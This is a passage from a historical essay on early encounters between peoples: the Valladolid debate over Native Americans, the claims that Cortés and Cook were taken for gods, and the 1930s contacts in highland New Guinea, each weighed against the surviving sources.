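It was hardly a debate in the modern sense. Sepúlveda spoke for three hours on 15 August, and Las Casas then read aloud from a very long manuscript. Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023) explain in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* that Sepúlveda wasn't there to hear him. Sepúlveda used a summary by Domingo de Soto, one of the judges, to write answers to twelve of Las Casas's objections. Las Casas wrote twelve replies before the second session in April 1551. He sharpened some of his insults before publishing the exchange in 1552, so the printed version is not a neutral record.

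### Natural slavery and kinds of barbarian

Aristotle thought that some people lacked the reason to govern themselves and were slaves by nature. In a dialogue excerpted in Columbia College's *The New World*, Sepúlveda applied this idea to Native Americans. He said they were as inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults, and that he might even compare the difference to that "between apes and men".

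Sepúlveda knew that the Mexicans had cities, trade and elected kings. He argued that necessity drives any people to build houses and trade, so these things proved only that the Mexicans were "not totally lacking in reason". They obeyed their kings willingly, which he took as a sign of a servile nature. He also dismissed their fine craftsmanship, on the grounds that spiders make things no human can copy. It is hard to think of any evidence that could have changed his mind, since he would have called the Mexicans savages if they had lacked cities and kings.

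Some historians think Sepúlveda has been misread. A 2021 book by Robert Gallagher and Edward Smither, excerpted on Perlego, presents him as defending paternal rule over a "childlike" people, not slavery. He did distinguish the philosophical idea of slavery from the legal one, and he proposed a servitude milder than what he thought Native people endured under their own kings. But he also wrote that if natural slaves refused to obey, their betters could justly subdue them by war, so the distinction might not have meant much to Native people.

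Las Casas replied that Sepúlveda had misunderstood Aristotle. He distinguished four meanings of "barbarian":

- people of any nation who behave with savage cruelty;
- people who speak a foreign language or have no writing;
- people who lack reason, laws and any ability to govern themselves;
- people who are not Christians.

Aristotle's natural slaves were only those without reason or laws, and Las Casas thought such people were rare everywhere. Elsewhere in the *Politics*, Aristotle described barbarian kingdoms with lawful governments. Las Casas's *In Defense of the Indians* (translated in 1974) put Native Americans in that group because they had kings, judges, laws, cities and commerce. Las Casas considered them barbarians only because of their languages and lack of European-style writing.

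He also pointed out that a Roman historian had called the ancient Spaniards barbaric and wild. He asked whether the Romans could therefore have shared out Sepúlveda's ancestors among themselves and sent them to the mines.

Las Casas then argued that his opponent would be wrong even if Native Americans were less intelligent. He said that everyone has a duty to imitate good people but nobody may force them to, so a wise man who takes away an ignorant man's liberty does him an injustice. This is a better defence than the list of cities and judges, which makes a people's freedom depend on doing well in a comparison that someone else designed.

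### Crimes, victims and converts

Sepúlveda's second argument was that idolatry, cannibalism and human sacrifice broke natural law, which binds everyone, so a Christian ruler could punish these practices anywhere. Las Casas answered that neither the Church nor the king had any right to judge people who had never been Christians and were living peacefully in their own lands.

He then partly defended human sacrifice. He reasoned that people owe God the most precious thing they have, and that without revelation it is hard to prove that this doesn't include human life. The Romans, the Gauls and the ancient inhabitants of Spain had all sacrificed people. He argued that those who sincerely took their gods for the true God were even obliged to defend them, and would sin if they did not.

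Sepúlveda's third argument was that the conquest rescued victims of human sacrifice. He claimed that the Mexicans had sacrificed more than 20,000 people a year, so thirty years of Spanish rule had saved 600,000 lives. Las Casas replied that the number had not reached even fifty a year. He said that twenty million people had died since the Spaniards came, which is more than thirty for each life Sepúlveda claimed the conquest had saved.

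Neither man's figures are reliable. Las Casas's estimate of human sacrifices was probably far too low, and he blamed Spanish violence for deaths caused mostly by disease, which neither man understood. His moral argument depends less on the numbers. He argued that an army may attack a fortress with children inside only if it has no other way to win a just war, and he believed that preaching alone would end human sacrifice.

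Finally, Sepúlveda argued that conquest would make Native Americans easier to convert. He accepted that nobody can force a person to believe, but thought a ruler could force people to listen. Borrowing from St Augustine, he said they might hate it at first, just as a delirious patient hates the doctor and a naughty boy hates the teacher.

Las Casas replied that Augustine had been writing about baptised heretics, over whom the Church already had authority. He accused Sepúlveda of inserting the word "infidels" into a quotation to hide this, and warned readers to look out for such tricks. He argued that the Apostles had left towns that would not listen to them, and that soldiers who robbed and raped would only teach people to hate Christianity. His experience in the Caribbean, where he had watched soldiers and missionaries at work, supported his point about soldiers.

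### What changed

Historians know of no verdict. The judges were supposed to send in written opinions, but few survive, and both men said they had won.

The Crown kept its ban on slavery and refused to let Sepúlveda's dialogue be published. It also licensed new expeditions within a few years. In 1573 Philip II told his officials to speak of "pacification" instead of "conquest" and to prefer peaceful methods, though he still permitted force.

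Forced labour continued, and the encomienda lasted into the eighteenth century in some regions. From the 1570s, officials in Peru drafted more than 13,000 Native men a year to work at the silver mines of Potosí, although they were legally free. In 1608, during a long war in Chile, the Crown made an exception to the ban on slavery and allowed soldiers to enslave captured Mapuche.

### The drowned Spaniard

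The Native side of these encounters is much harder to recover. One famous story seems to show people in Puerto Rico investigating for themselves what the Spaniards were. Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo, a colonial official and chronicler, published it in his *General History of the Indies* in 1535. Vassar's *Book XVI, Chapter VIII* provides an English translation.

In Oviedo's account, the island's chiefs wanted to revolt but feared that the Spaniards were immortal children of the sun. A chief called Urayoán offered to find out. He fed a young traveller named Salcedo and gave him an escort of fifteen or twenty men. When they reached a river, the men offered to carry Salcedo across, then held him underwater until he drowned. They laid him on the bank, begged his pardon and asked him to get up. After three days he began to smell, but they still had doubts, so Urayoán sent others to look and finally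 came himself. Once the body had plainly rotted, the chiefs began their rebellion.

There was a revolt in Puerto Rico in about 1511, and an ambush of a lone traveller is plausible. The motive is much less certain. Salcedo was the only Spaniard present, the chiefs had met in secret, and Oviedo, who first crossed the Atlantic in 1514, doesn't say who told him. Coello de la Rosa, in *El héroe cidiano en la conquista de San Juan de Puerto Rico*, finds that this part of Oviedo's book uses classical and medieval models to portray the conquerors as Christian heroes. A story in which the enemy mistakes two hundred soldiers for immortals suits that purpose well. Later versions, such as the one in *The life and voyages of Christopher Colombus*, repeat the story without adding an independent witness.

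Sepúlveda relied on the same book at Valladolid, and Las Casas replied that it contained "almost as many lies as pages". Las Casas was hardly impartial, but neither was Oviedo, who had worked as a gold inspector for the colonial government. The killing probably happened in some form, but the long watch over the corpse is hearsay.

The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss made the story famous in *Race et Histoire* (1952). He wrote that while the Spaniards were sending commissions to find out whether Native people had souls, the Native people were drowning white prisoners to find out whether their bodies would rot. He told it to show that denying other people's humanity is a widespread human habit. Many peoples call themselves "the men" or "the good ones" and call their neighbours things like "louse eggs". A European who dismissed others as barbarians was therefore behaving much like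 the people he despised.

Lévi-Strauss embellished the story, turning Oviedo's one drowned traveller into several prisoners. His account of Spanish commissions investigating whether Native people had souls is also doubtful. The closest match is a 1517 inquiry on Hispaniola, in which three friars asked settlers whether Native people were able to live in freedom without supervision, not whether they had souls.

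In *Perspectival Anthropology and the Method of Controlled Equivocation*, the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro (2004) argued that the two tests were meant to answer different questions. In his account, the Europeans asked whether Native people had souls like their own, but never doubted that they had bodies, since animals have bodies too. The Native people believed that animals and spirits have souls, so they assumed the Europeans did too and asked what kind of body they had.

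He based this on ideas that anthropologists have recorded among many Amazonian peoples, who hold that every kind of being has the same sort of soul and sees itself as human, but that beings with different bodies live in different worlds. A jaguar, for example, sees manioc beer where a person sees blood. On this view, one should examine a stranger's body to learn what the stranger is.

The evidence for this elegant reading is thin. The Amazonian ideas come from modern fieldwork on the mainland, not from Puerto Rico in 1511. Jakešová acknowledges in *Bodies in Multiple Worlds* that they do not appear in the colonial texts, and Viveiros de Castro himself has called perspectivism "my concept". Oviedo's story also has a simpler explanation, which is that people planning a war want to know whether the enemy can die. The reading's account of the Europeans fits the evidence no better. The participants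 at Valladolid disagreed about Native Americans' reason and rank, but none of them doubted that Native Americans had souls, because there would have been no point in converting people without them.

A more modest version of the idea seems right. People investigate strangers using the categories they already have, so two groups may both ask whether the other is "human" and mean different things by the word.

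### Recognition and self-interest

Recognising Native Americans as human did not stop the Spaniards from exploiting them. The pope called them true men in 1537 and the Crown banned their enslavement in 1542, yet Spaniards still used forced labour in the mines a generation later. Sepúlveda, for example, could grant that Native Americans had reason and souls and still conclude that they should work for others.

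But recognition did give Native people some legal protection. They could sue in Spanish courts, and often did. In 1516 Las Casas himself proposed bringing in African slaves to spare the Native population, a suggestion he later bitterly regretted. Spanish theologians accepted that Africans were human too, but Charles V never suspended the slave trade while scholars debated it, and colonists could legally buy and sell Africans for more than three centuries. Legal protection seems to have helped those who had it, but it did not automatically extend to the next group whose labour the colonists wanted.

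Groups' opinions about Native people largely followed their financial interests. Nearly all the settlers questioned in 1517 said that Native people could not manage on their own. According to EBSCO's summary, defenders of the encomienda argued that forced labour was necessary because Native people did not know how to work for themselves. In 1554 the town council of Mexico City voted to send Sepúlveda a present of jewels and clothing. Protecting Native people also protected the Crown's power, because the Crown collected tribute from them and did not want the settlers to become a hereditary nobility across the ocean.

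Individuals' views are harder to predict from their self-interest. Las Casas held an encomienda and gave it up in 1514, which makes him a better witness than someone with nothing to lose. Sepúlveda owned no mines and had no Native labourers. Las Casas claimed that "tyrannical men" had persuaded Sepúlveda to write, but Sepúlveda may have believed what he read in Aristotle. Self-interest is a better explanation of which arguments the settlers rewarded than of who thought of them.

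### One descent from Adam

One objection to using this case as a precedent for meeting another species is that the two men at Valladolid were arguing about rank within a single species. Both believed that Native Americans descended from Adam and Eve, as the *Requerimiento* had said.

The case for Native Americans relied heavily on the belief that they, like Europeans, were descended from Adam. This made them people whom Christ had died to save, so even Sepúlveda had to present conquest as being for their own good. A newly discovered being not descended from Adam would have lacked that protection, and we can't know how the judges would have regarded it.

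The objection is weaker against the rest of the exchange. Sepúlveda based his case for mastery on a supposed difference in reason and conduct, which did not require separate ancestry. Las Casas answered with evidence of laws, cities and government, which an observer could look for in any species. He also argued that superior wisdom gives nobody the right to take away another's liberty. He wrote this only about human beings, but the argument would still make sense between two groups with no common ancestor.

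## Whether Mexicans and Hawaiians took Europeans for gods

Oviedo's tale of the drowned Spaniard is one of many in which the people Europeans met take them for immortals or gods. The two most famous examples are Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519, and Captain James Cook, who first reached Hawaii in 1778. People often conclude from such stories that hosts who meet strangers with much better technology will be too awed to resist. The evidence for the Mexican story is poor, and although the evidence from Hawaii is better, two eminent anthropologists argued for years about what it means.

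### The return of Quetzalcoatl

In the usual version of the story, the Mexica, who ruled the Aztec empire from the island city of Tenochtitlan, believed that the god Quetzalcoatl had gone east and promised to return in a certain year. Cortés happened to land that year. The emperor Moctezuma took him for the god, lost his nerve and let a few hundred Spaniards into the capital.

The historian Camilla Townsend argued against this story in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), beginning with the dates of the documents. Cortés's letters to the king are the only account that a participant certainly wrote during the war, and he never wrote that anyone took him for a god. Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's former chaplain, was one of the first people to make the claim in print, in 1552, and he had never crossed the Atlantic. No account in Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, survives from the 1520s or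 1530s.

Cortés's silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had sailed without permission, needed the king's pardon, and might not have wanted to tell a Catholic monarch that people were worshipping him. The history of the legend is stronger evidence. Townsend relies here on Susan Gillespie, who studied every sixteenth-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl. Before the conquest, he was a feathered serpent and sometimes the wind, and his name was also a title for priests. There is no evidence from that time of a story in which he left or promised to return. After the conquest, writers told of an exiled ruler, a mortal man called Huemac or Topiltzin. Authors writing in Spanish began to call him Quetzalcoatl in the 1540s. The whole story first appears in the 1560s, in the Florentine Codex, an encyclopedia of Mexica life that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua (Nahuatl-speaking)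 assistants.

The story also has internal problems. In the codex, the Mexica had already taken another captain for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which undermines the claim that they took Cortés for the god because of the year he arrived. Quetzalcoatl was not a leading god in Tenochtitlan. His main city was Cholula, and Townsend writes that Cholula was the only city in the empire to organise an attack on Cortés as he marched inland. The attack is less certain, because Cortés said that he had discovered an ambush there and struck first, and he may have invented the ambush to excuse a massacre. But neither an ambush nor a massacre suggests that the Cholulans were in awe of him.

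Sahagún's assistants had a motive for believing in a prophecy. Many came from families of priests and nobles, whom others blamed for failing to foresee the Spaniards' arrival. If there had been omens, their grandfathers had not been taken by surprise. Another historian, Felipe Fernández-Armesto, noticed that the omens in the codex closely match passages in Greek and Latin books that the assistants could have read at school.

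### A word wider than "god"

Townsend accepts that Nahuas often called the Spaniards *teteo*, the plural of *teotl*, and that the Spaniards translated this as "gods". Nahuas normally identified a person by home town or social role, but the Spaniards had neither in the world the Nahuas knew, so the Nahuas needed something else to call them.

A *teotl* could be a god, a dangerous being that nobody controlled, or a person who played a god in a ceremony. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, tells a story that makes little sense if the word meant only "god". Some of the Spaniards' local allies wanted help against the Mexica. Cortés wanted to encourage the idea that the Spaniards were *teteo* (the plural of *teotl*), so as a trick he sent them Heredia, an old musketeer who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye. Heredia fired his gun in the air as he walked through the forest. The allies told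 neighbouring towns that they were bringing a *teotl* to kill their enemies. The allies seem to have meant a fearsome sorcerer.

Nahuas also changed what they called Cortés as power shifted. In Nahuatl texts, speakers call him *tlatoani*, or king, once he has authority over them. During an argument about gold after the surrender, an angry priest called him *teotl* and refused to pay, while the defeated ruler used a word for an earthly lord. Townsend infers that *teotl* suited a powerful outsider to whom the speaker owed nothing. On that reading, the word did not imply worship. The Spaniards liked the title, and some complained when friars told the Nahuas to call them Christians instead.

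The scholar of religion Molly Bassett, in *Meeting the Gods*, agrees that "god" is a misleading translation but takes the religious meaning more seriously. According to the Florentine Codex, Moctezuma sent Cortés the masks, capes and headdresses of several gods. A person who wore them could become a god's *teixiptla*, or local embodiment, and the Mexica sometimes sacrificed these embodiments. Bassett suggests that they hoped to turn Cortés into one. Her sources were written at least forty years after the meeting, and she says she is studying the stories people told rather than the "true" history. Still, if she is right, the Mexica could have treated Cortés as divine while planning to kill him.

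The literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov gave the best-known modern defence of the older view in *The Conquest of America*. He argued that the Spaniards won because they were better at handling signs. They asked other people what to do next, while the Mexica looked to the world for omens to tell them what was happening. In his view, this made the Mexica slow to improvise, and their belief that the Spaniards were gods paralysed them. He did not think they were naturally inferior, and he pointed out that Native people learned Spanish faster than the Spaniards learned their languages. Townsend objects that Todorov used speeches written down in the 1550s as if they recorded what Moctezuma thought in 1519.

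In *Romancing the Scribe*, a review of Townsend's later book *Fifth Sun*, the historian of religions Davíd Carrasco complained that she plays down religion and puts "her thoughts into Aztec minds". He wrote that the Mexica believed political fortunes depended on cosmic forces, which they could influence by sacrifice. This is a reasonable caution about her account of Mexica motives, but it does not support the legend of Quetzalcoatl's return, because people can be very religious without taking a particular stranger for a particular god.

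### What the Mexica did about Spanish weapons

Townsend thinks the Mexica quickly saw that the Spaniards had better technology and responded to it intelligently. After the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, Moctezuma had the coast watched. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, ships and horses, which Nahuas first called "deer". His messengers followed the Spaniards from town to town.

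By the time Cortés approached the capital, Moctezuma knew that the Spaniards won battles in open country. Townsend argues that he could not risk a battle with heavy losses in sight of his subjects, who obeyed the Mexica because the Mexica seemed unbeatable. López de Gómara also thought Moctezuma let the Spaniards in mainly because he feared a revolt. Letting them in gave him a chance to study them and perhaps to outlast them.

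When war came, Mexica fighters improvised, contrary to Todorov's view that they could not. They made very long spears to use against horsemen and learned to zigzag their canoes so that gunners could not aim at them. They lured two Spanish boats into shallow water and captured them. They also tried to use captured crossbowmen, but the shots went astray. When they captured a cannon but had no powder for it, they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from recovering it.

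The Mexica could not overcome the larger disadvantages. Steel armour stopped most of their arrows, a few horsemen could break up a crowd, and ships kept bringing more men and powder. Townsend thinks that this expedition or a later one was bound to win. She traces the gap in technology to the earlier start of farming in Eurasia, not to any difference in intelligence. In *Progress, Technology, Nature* (2025), the political theorist Didier Zúñiga objects to this emphasis on technology, arguing that some histories of the Aztecs that seem anti-colonial still treat Western science and technology as the main way to improve human life. But one can explain who won a war without judging whose way of life was better. A more practical difficulty with the emphasis on technology is that the Spaniards were too few to win on their own, however good their weapons were.

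### Tlaxcala, other allies and smallpox

Cortés met many rival governments in Mexico. The Mexica took tribute from hundreds of towns, many of which resented it, and the state of Tlaxcala had never submitted to them. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés when he arrived in 1519, then made peace and became his most important allies.

The Tlaxcalans had at least two reasons to make peace with the Spaniards. They hated the Mexica and could not risk having a second powerful enemy, and the Spaniards were destroying their country. Cortés wrote that he burned more than ten villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses. He thought the Tlaxcalans had submitted to save their homes and families.

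The alliance with Tlaxcala survived a disaster in June 1520, when the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed between 400 and 600 of them and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans on the causeways. The Tlaxcalans could have finished off the weakened survivors, but they took them in. Moctezuma had earlier offered a year's tax relief to towns that stayed loyal. Towns faced a more immediate threat from Cortés, who burned those that received Mexica envoys.

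During the final siege in 1521, the Mexica captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, and many of Cortés's allies went home. They later returned, and the usual explanation is that Mexica priests had promised victory within eight days and it did not come. Townsend points out that in Cortés's letter the allies return just after a ship has arrived with powder and crossbows. The order of two sentences is slim evidence that the supplies brought them back, and the allies could easily have had both reasons.

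Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with another Spanish expedition, sent to arrest Cortés. It spread through Tenochtitlan after the Spaniards had fled, and Cuitlahuac, Moctezuma's successor, died of it within about three months of taking power. Townsend recounts in NEH's *The History of the Aztecs on their Terms* (2020) that one of Moctezuma's daughters also caught it. Townsend doubts that the disease decided the war, since it also killed the Native allies on whom Cortés depended. But most Spaniards had survived smallpox as children, and when it killed allied rulers, Cortés had a say in choosing their successors. The epidemic therefore probably increased his power within the alliance, even if it weakened both armies.

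The historian Matthew Restall calls the conflict the "Spanish-Aztec War" and treats the Spaniards as one faction among several. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, they made up about one soldier in two hundred on their own side. At least 2,600 Spaniards had landed since 1519, and about two thirds of them had died by the time Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, when 980 were in the city. The reviewer regards the real victors as Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, a city that had once ruled the empire in partnership with the Mexica.

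Restall's point about numbers and Townsend's point about weapons are compatible. Spanish arms and ships made Cortés worth joining, and the allies supplied almost all of the army. The Tlaxcalans used the alliance to turn dangerous strangers against an old enemy, and it worked. They did not foresee that the Spaniards would keep coming. Native nobles went on governing many cities for generations, but the Native population fell by about 90% in eighty years, and settlers replaced the people who had died.

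### Cook's reception in Hawaii

Cook came as an explorer, and Britain did not conquer Hawaii after his visit. He stopped at the islands in 1778, and later sailed around the largest of them before anchoring in Kealakekua Bay on 17 January 1779. He arrived during the Makahiki, a festival of about four months in honour of Lono, a god of fertility and rain. For 23 days of the festival, priests carried Lono's image around the island and war was forbidden. The image was a long pole with a crosspiece hung with white cloth and feathers.

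The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that Hawaiians received Cook as Lono. His best evidence is a ceremony that Cook's lieutenant, James King, described in his journal. A priest named Koah led Cook into a temple, where Koah and King held Cook's arms out to either side. Other men brought a baked pig, coconuts and other food while the crowd repeated "Erono", King's spelling of Lono. One priest rubbed Cook's face, hands and arms with chewed coconut, and then Koah and another man fed him. Sahlins (1989), in *Captain Cook at Hawaii*, compared this with two Hawaiian descriptions of how chiefs received Lono's image during the Makahiki. The chiefs fed the man who carried the image and rubbed the image with chewed coconut, while people called out greetings to Lono. The image was a pole with a crosspiece, and Cook had the same shape when his arms were held out.

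Cook left early in February, but a storm damaged a mast and he had to return. Times Higher Education summarises the theory that he was now out of step with the ritual calendar. On 14 February, after someone stole a boat, Cook went ashore to take the king, Kalani'ōpu'u, hostage, and Hawaiians killed him. Sahlins agreed that nobody had planned the killing, but he saw it as a sequel to the Makahiki, in which the king ritually overcomes Lono. That interpretation is the weakest part of his account, because people who see armed strangers trying to carry off their king have reason enough to attack them.

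Sahlins also collected testimony from after Cook's death. Soon after he died, two priests secretly brought the British a piece of his body and asked when "the Erono" would return. King recorded the question, and two shipmates confirmed that Hawaiians expected Cook to come back, though another officer, William Bligh, said King was wrong. In 1791 Hawaiians asked the trader James Colnett the same thing and blamed Cook's anger for two volcanic eruptions. In 1806 William Mariner heard that priests carried Cook's bones in a procession every year. The British thought they had buried nearly all the bones at sea, so the relics may have come from someone else, but that hardly affects what people believed about them.

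### Was the god a European invention?

The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere replied in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992) that Europeans, not Hawaiians, had made Cook a god. He argued that Europeans had arrived with the idea already in their heads. Francis Drake and John Smith, for example, had both reported that Native Americans took them for gods, and Drake did not know the language of the people he described. Obeyesekere added that the main journals from Cook's ships do not describe Hawaiians making a god of him, and that clearer hints appear only in the official edition published in London. *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins* (Borofsky 1997) reviews the dispute and includes comments from both scholars.

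Obeyesekere also thought that Sahlins had made Hawaiians seem unable to think practically. He believed that they, like people in every culture, had "practical rationality", the ability to weigh up a problem by practical criteria. In his view they made Cook a chief and named him Lono, as one might name someone after a saint. The Hawaiian artist and historian Herb Kawainui Kane found a political motive plausible. Kalani'ōpu'u had failed four times to conquer the neighbouring island of Maui, and Pacific chiefs often invited European captains to join their wars. Kalani'ōpu'u may have treated Cook lavishly so that Cook would feel obliged to him.

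Sahlins replied in *How "Natives" Think* (1995), accusing Obeyesekere of replacing Hawaiian ideas with those of an imaginary sensible native who could have come from anywhere. According to Kirkus Reviews, one of his main complaints was that Obeyesekere silenced Hawaiian witnesses by dismissing their testimony as tainted by Western influence. Sahlins held that different cultures have different rationalities. Sociologist Steven Lukes's *Different cultures, different rationalities?* connects this to an older philosophical dispute about whether we can judge other people's beliefs by our own standards of what is rational and real.

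Borofsky checked the references and found more errors on Obeyesekere's side. For instance, Obeyesekere wrote that Sahlins thought Hawaiian culture simply reproduced itself, but Sahlins had written that, strictly speaking, this does not happen. Borofsky also asked why, if the story was a European myth, the British did not report that other Polynesians took Cook for a god. Obeyesekere replied that only Hawaiians prostrated themselves before Cook in a way that looked like worship, and only they called him Lono. He may well be right, but then something Hawaiians did gave rise to the story.

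The two positions are closer than they sound. Hawaiians used the word *akua* for powerful beings, whether invisible spirits or living people, and thought high chiefs had something divine about them. The anthropologist Valerio Valeri thought Lono the chief and Lono the god contradict each other only if one applies a foreign idea of divinity. Sahlins himself insisted that Hawaiians had not "mistaken" Cook for Lono but had recognised him as one of the forms Lono could take. Kane compared this to Catholics who see the pope as a manifestation of Christ without confusing the two. He also pointed out that another man at Kealakekua, Omeeah, had the title Lono and that commoners prostrated themselves before him too.

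Much of the later testimony does not help to decide whether Hawaiians took Cook for the god Lono or for a chief. They also enshrined and deified the bones of great chiefs, so we would expect a cult of Cook's bones even if they had thought of him as a chief. The ceremony of January 1779 is better evidence for Sahlins's view that they took him for Lono, because they fed and anointed Cook very much as they did Lono's image. The Hawaiian descriptions of the festival date from decades later, but one of the writers had seen it as an adult and had not attended a mission school.

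Hawaiians probably disagreed among themselves. Borofsky found that the priests of Lono, who had the most to gain if Lono had come, kept supplying the British with food and ordered commoners to prostrate themselves when Cook landed. Chiefs did not prostrate themselves, and King thought the warrior chiefs looked after their own interests. Most likely, the priests treated Cook as a form of Lono, at least during the festival, while the chiefs treated him as an equal who was at first useful and later dangerous.

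### Records made by victors and their pupils

Pupils of missionaries wrote important accounts of both events. In 1988 three scholars in Copenhagen argued that Hawaiian students at an American mission school had invented Cook's divinity in the 1830s. Sahlins replied that the missionaries detested the old religion and distrusted British influence, so they had no reason to encourage a legend that glorified both. He could also cite witnesses from before the first missionaries arrived in 1820. Neither argument supports the Mexican legend, because Sahagún's assistants had a reason to want a prophecy and nobody has found the full story in an earlier source.

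Texts by pupils can still be valuable. The historian James Lockhart noticed that the Florentine Codex's account of the conquest reads like two documents. The first half describes comets and Moctezuma's private terrors. The second, which begins with the uprising against the Spaniards, is a detailed military record. The old men interviewed in the 1550s had probably fought in the war as young warriors, but they had not sat in Moctezuma's council, and most of those who had were dead. Readers can judge each passage by whether the informant could have seen what he described.

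Evidence is even stronger when enemies agree. During the siege the Spaniards built a catapult, and Cortés admitted in a letter that his carpenters could not make it work. Nahuas remembered the stone falling almost straight down and the Spaniards jabbing their fingers in one another's faces. Neither side copied the other, and Cortés had no reason to invent his own failure.

Moctezuma's supposed submission is harder to judge. Cortés wrote that the emperor had accepted the Spanish king as his lord. This helped Cortés under Spanish law, because it made the later uprising a rebellion, and Spain's jurists cared whether a war was just. Restall doubts that the submission happened, but his reviewer objects that several soldiers reported it too, some of them while testifying against Cortés in 1526. Their agreement makes it likely that Moctezuma said something of the kind, but it is poor evidence that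 he meant to give up his empire. He was speaking an elaborate courtly Nahuatl, in which a host might humble himself out of politeness. The soldiers heard him through two interpreters, and all of them stood to gain if the conquest was lawful.

Historians can establish much of what Mexicans and Hawaiians did, because outsiders could see it and people with opposing interests described it. Their beliefs are much less certain, because the evidence usually comes from translated speeches or the memories of people who already knew how things had turned out. Researchers later interviewed New Guinea highlanders who had taken strangers for spirits, but no one interviewed Moctezuma's councillors.

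## First contacts in New Guinea and Amazonia within living memory

In 1930 about a million people lived in the mountainous interior of eastern New Guinea, growing sweet potatoes and raising pigs in broad, fertile valleys. Australia governed the territory, and its officials thought these mountains were nearly empty. A long chain of traders brought the highlanders shells from the coast but very little news. The World Rainforest Movement, an environmental organisation, quotes a highlander named Gerigl Gande, who recalled in the 1980s, "We thought no one existed apart from ourselves and our enemies." Some of the highlanders, and some of the Australians who walked into their valleys, lived long enough to describe the meeting to interviewers.

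### The Leahy expeditions

Michael Leahy, a gold prospector from Queensland, first passed through the eastern highlands in mid-1930 with a partner, Michael Dwyer. That November they came back with nineteen carriers from nearer the coast and entered the central Goroka Valley. In *A History of Contact and Change in the Goroka Valley*, Munster (1986) used diaries, official reports and interviews with 94 New Guineans and Europeans to reconstruct what followed.

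Leahy's brothers James and Daniel joined the later expeditions. A mining company paid for test drilling, and by the end of 1932 the Leahys had built an airstrip. They found too little gold at Goroka and moved west in 1933 to the country around Mount Hagen.

Leahy carried a film camera. About fifty years later, his son gave two hours of the footage to the Australian filmmakers Robin Anderson and Bob Connolly, according to Australian Screen's *First Contact*. They added interviews with the two surviving brothers and with highlanders who had watched them arrive, and released the film, also called *First Contact*, in 1983. Connolly told friends it was like having both Cortés on the Aztecs and "the Aztecs on Cortez", according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Reckoning*.

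### Working out what the strangers were

Many highlanders remembered being afraid. Gopu Ataiamelahu, from a village near Goroka, wondered if the strangers had come from the heavens to kill everyone. Another witness recalled that people thought the strangers' smell might be deadly, so they held scented leaves over their noses.

People in the Goroka Valley interpreted the expedition through ideas they already had. They believed the dead lived in the east, where the sun rises, and the expedition came from the east. Munster writes that nobody could decide whether the two pale men were ancestors or spirits from the sky, but people were sure the dark-skinned carriers were their own dead relatives. The steel tools also seemed familiar. In about 1900 a Goroka trading party had bought a steel blade that had passed from hand to hand across the mountains. It originally came from Nicolai Mikloucho-Maclay,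 a Russian scientist who had lived on the north coast in the 1870s. The sellers said it came from a strange being called Makarai. When Leahy and Dwyer began trading axes and knives, people concluded that Makarai had arrived.

The anthropologist Strathern (2013), in *Artifacts of history*, observes that the arrival of Europeans in the Pacific was often "something less than a surprise", because people took them for known beings who had returned. Europeans often assume that they astonished everyone they met. But many highlanders were guessing at what the Europeans were. One, quoted in O'Reilly's *The Last First Contact*, said "We were confused" and remembered asking whether the white man had come from the ground, the sky or the water.

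The highlanders looked for bodily evidence of what the strangers were. In Connolly and Anderson's film, a man recalls that someone hid and watched where the visitors went to relieve themselves. After the visitors left, others inspected the place and decided from the smell that the strangers' excrement was like their own, though their skin might be different. Women who had slept with members of the expeditions said that this was how they knew the strangers were men. In Oviedo's story, Puerto Ricans settled a similar question by drowning a traveller and watching his body. The highlanders found their answer without killing anyone, and the people who tell the story were there.

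The belief that the strangers were spirits faded over months or a few years. Munster thinks that by the end of 1933, three years after the first visit, people in the Goroka Valley were coming to accept that the strangers were mortals with unusual wealth and weapons. For much of that time, no Europeans were in the valley. Where visitors stayed and hired workers, people could have learned this much sooner.

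### Shells, steel and rivals

The Leahys paid for food with steel tools and seashells. Shells were a form of wealth in the highlands because so few got that far from the sea. The prospectors brought them in by the planeload, and the highlanders had no way of knowing that the supply was practically unlimited. In *First Contact*, a review of Connolly and Anderson's book, Yee (1993) says that the influx wrecked the local economy.

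Many communities tried to keep the visitors and their goods from moving on to rivals. The Tlaxcalans had also seen that powerful strangers could be useful against an enemy, though they wanted an army rather than goods. In 1933 Leahy's party was travelling towards Mount Hagen with a government officer, Jim Taylor, when a crowd gathered and some people began snatching things from the carriers. Ndika Nikints, who was in the crowd, remembered others shouting that they would take everything. He then heard the crack of gunfire, which killed three men, and thought that lightning was eating people.

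According to Smithsonian magazine, Michael Leahy would shoot a pig in front of people he had just met, to show them what a rifle did. If a leader tried to gather his warriors for a raid, Leahy and his armed New Guinean assistants shot some of the men. Daniel Leahy defended the shootings in the film, saying that otherwise the highlanders would have killed the whole party, and that the gold had nothing to do with it. The brothers were sometimes in danger, but they had come for the gold. They could have turned back when armed men blocked the path.

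The colonial government had rules that might have prevented some of this. It required permits to enter the highlands, banned visitors from entering villages and allowed them to shoot only in self-defence. But it needed revenue from gold, so it gave permits to miners, and it had few officers to supervise them. Other colonists wanted labourers. In 1936 the *Rabaul Times* complained that New Guineans worked badly for Europeans because they all owned land and did not fear dismissal.

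### The Strickland–Purari patrol

On 1 January 1935 Jack Hides, a patrol officer, set out to cross the unexplored country between the Strickland and Purari rivers with one other Australian, ten police and 28 carriers. He expected to buy food along the way. The patrol passed through the lands of six peoples who had never met Europeans. For *Like People You See in a Dream*, the anthropologists Schieffelin and Crittenden later retraced the route with several colleagues and collected the memories of people who had seen the patrol.

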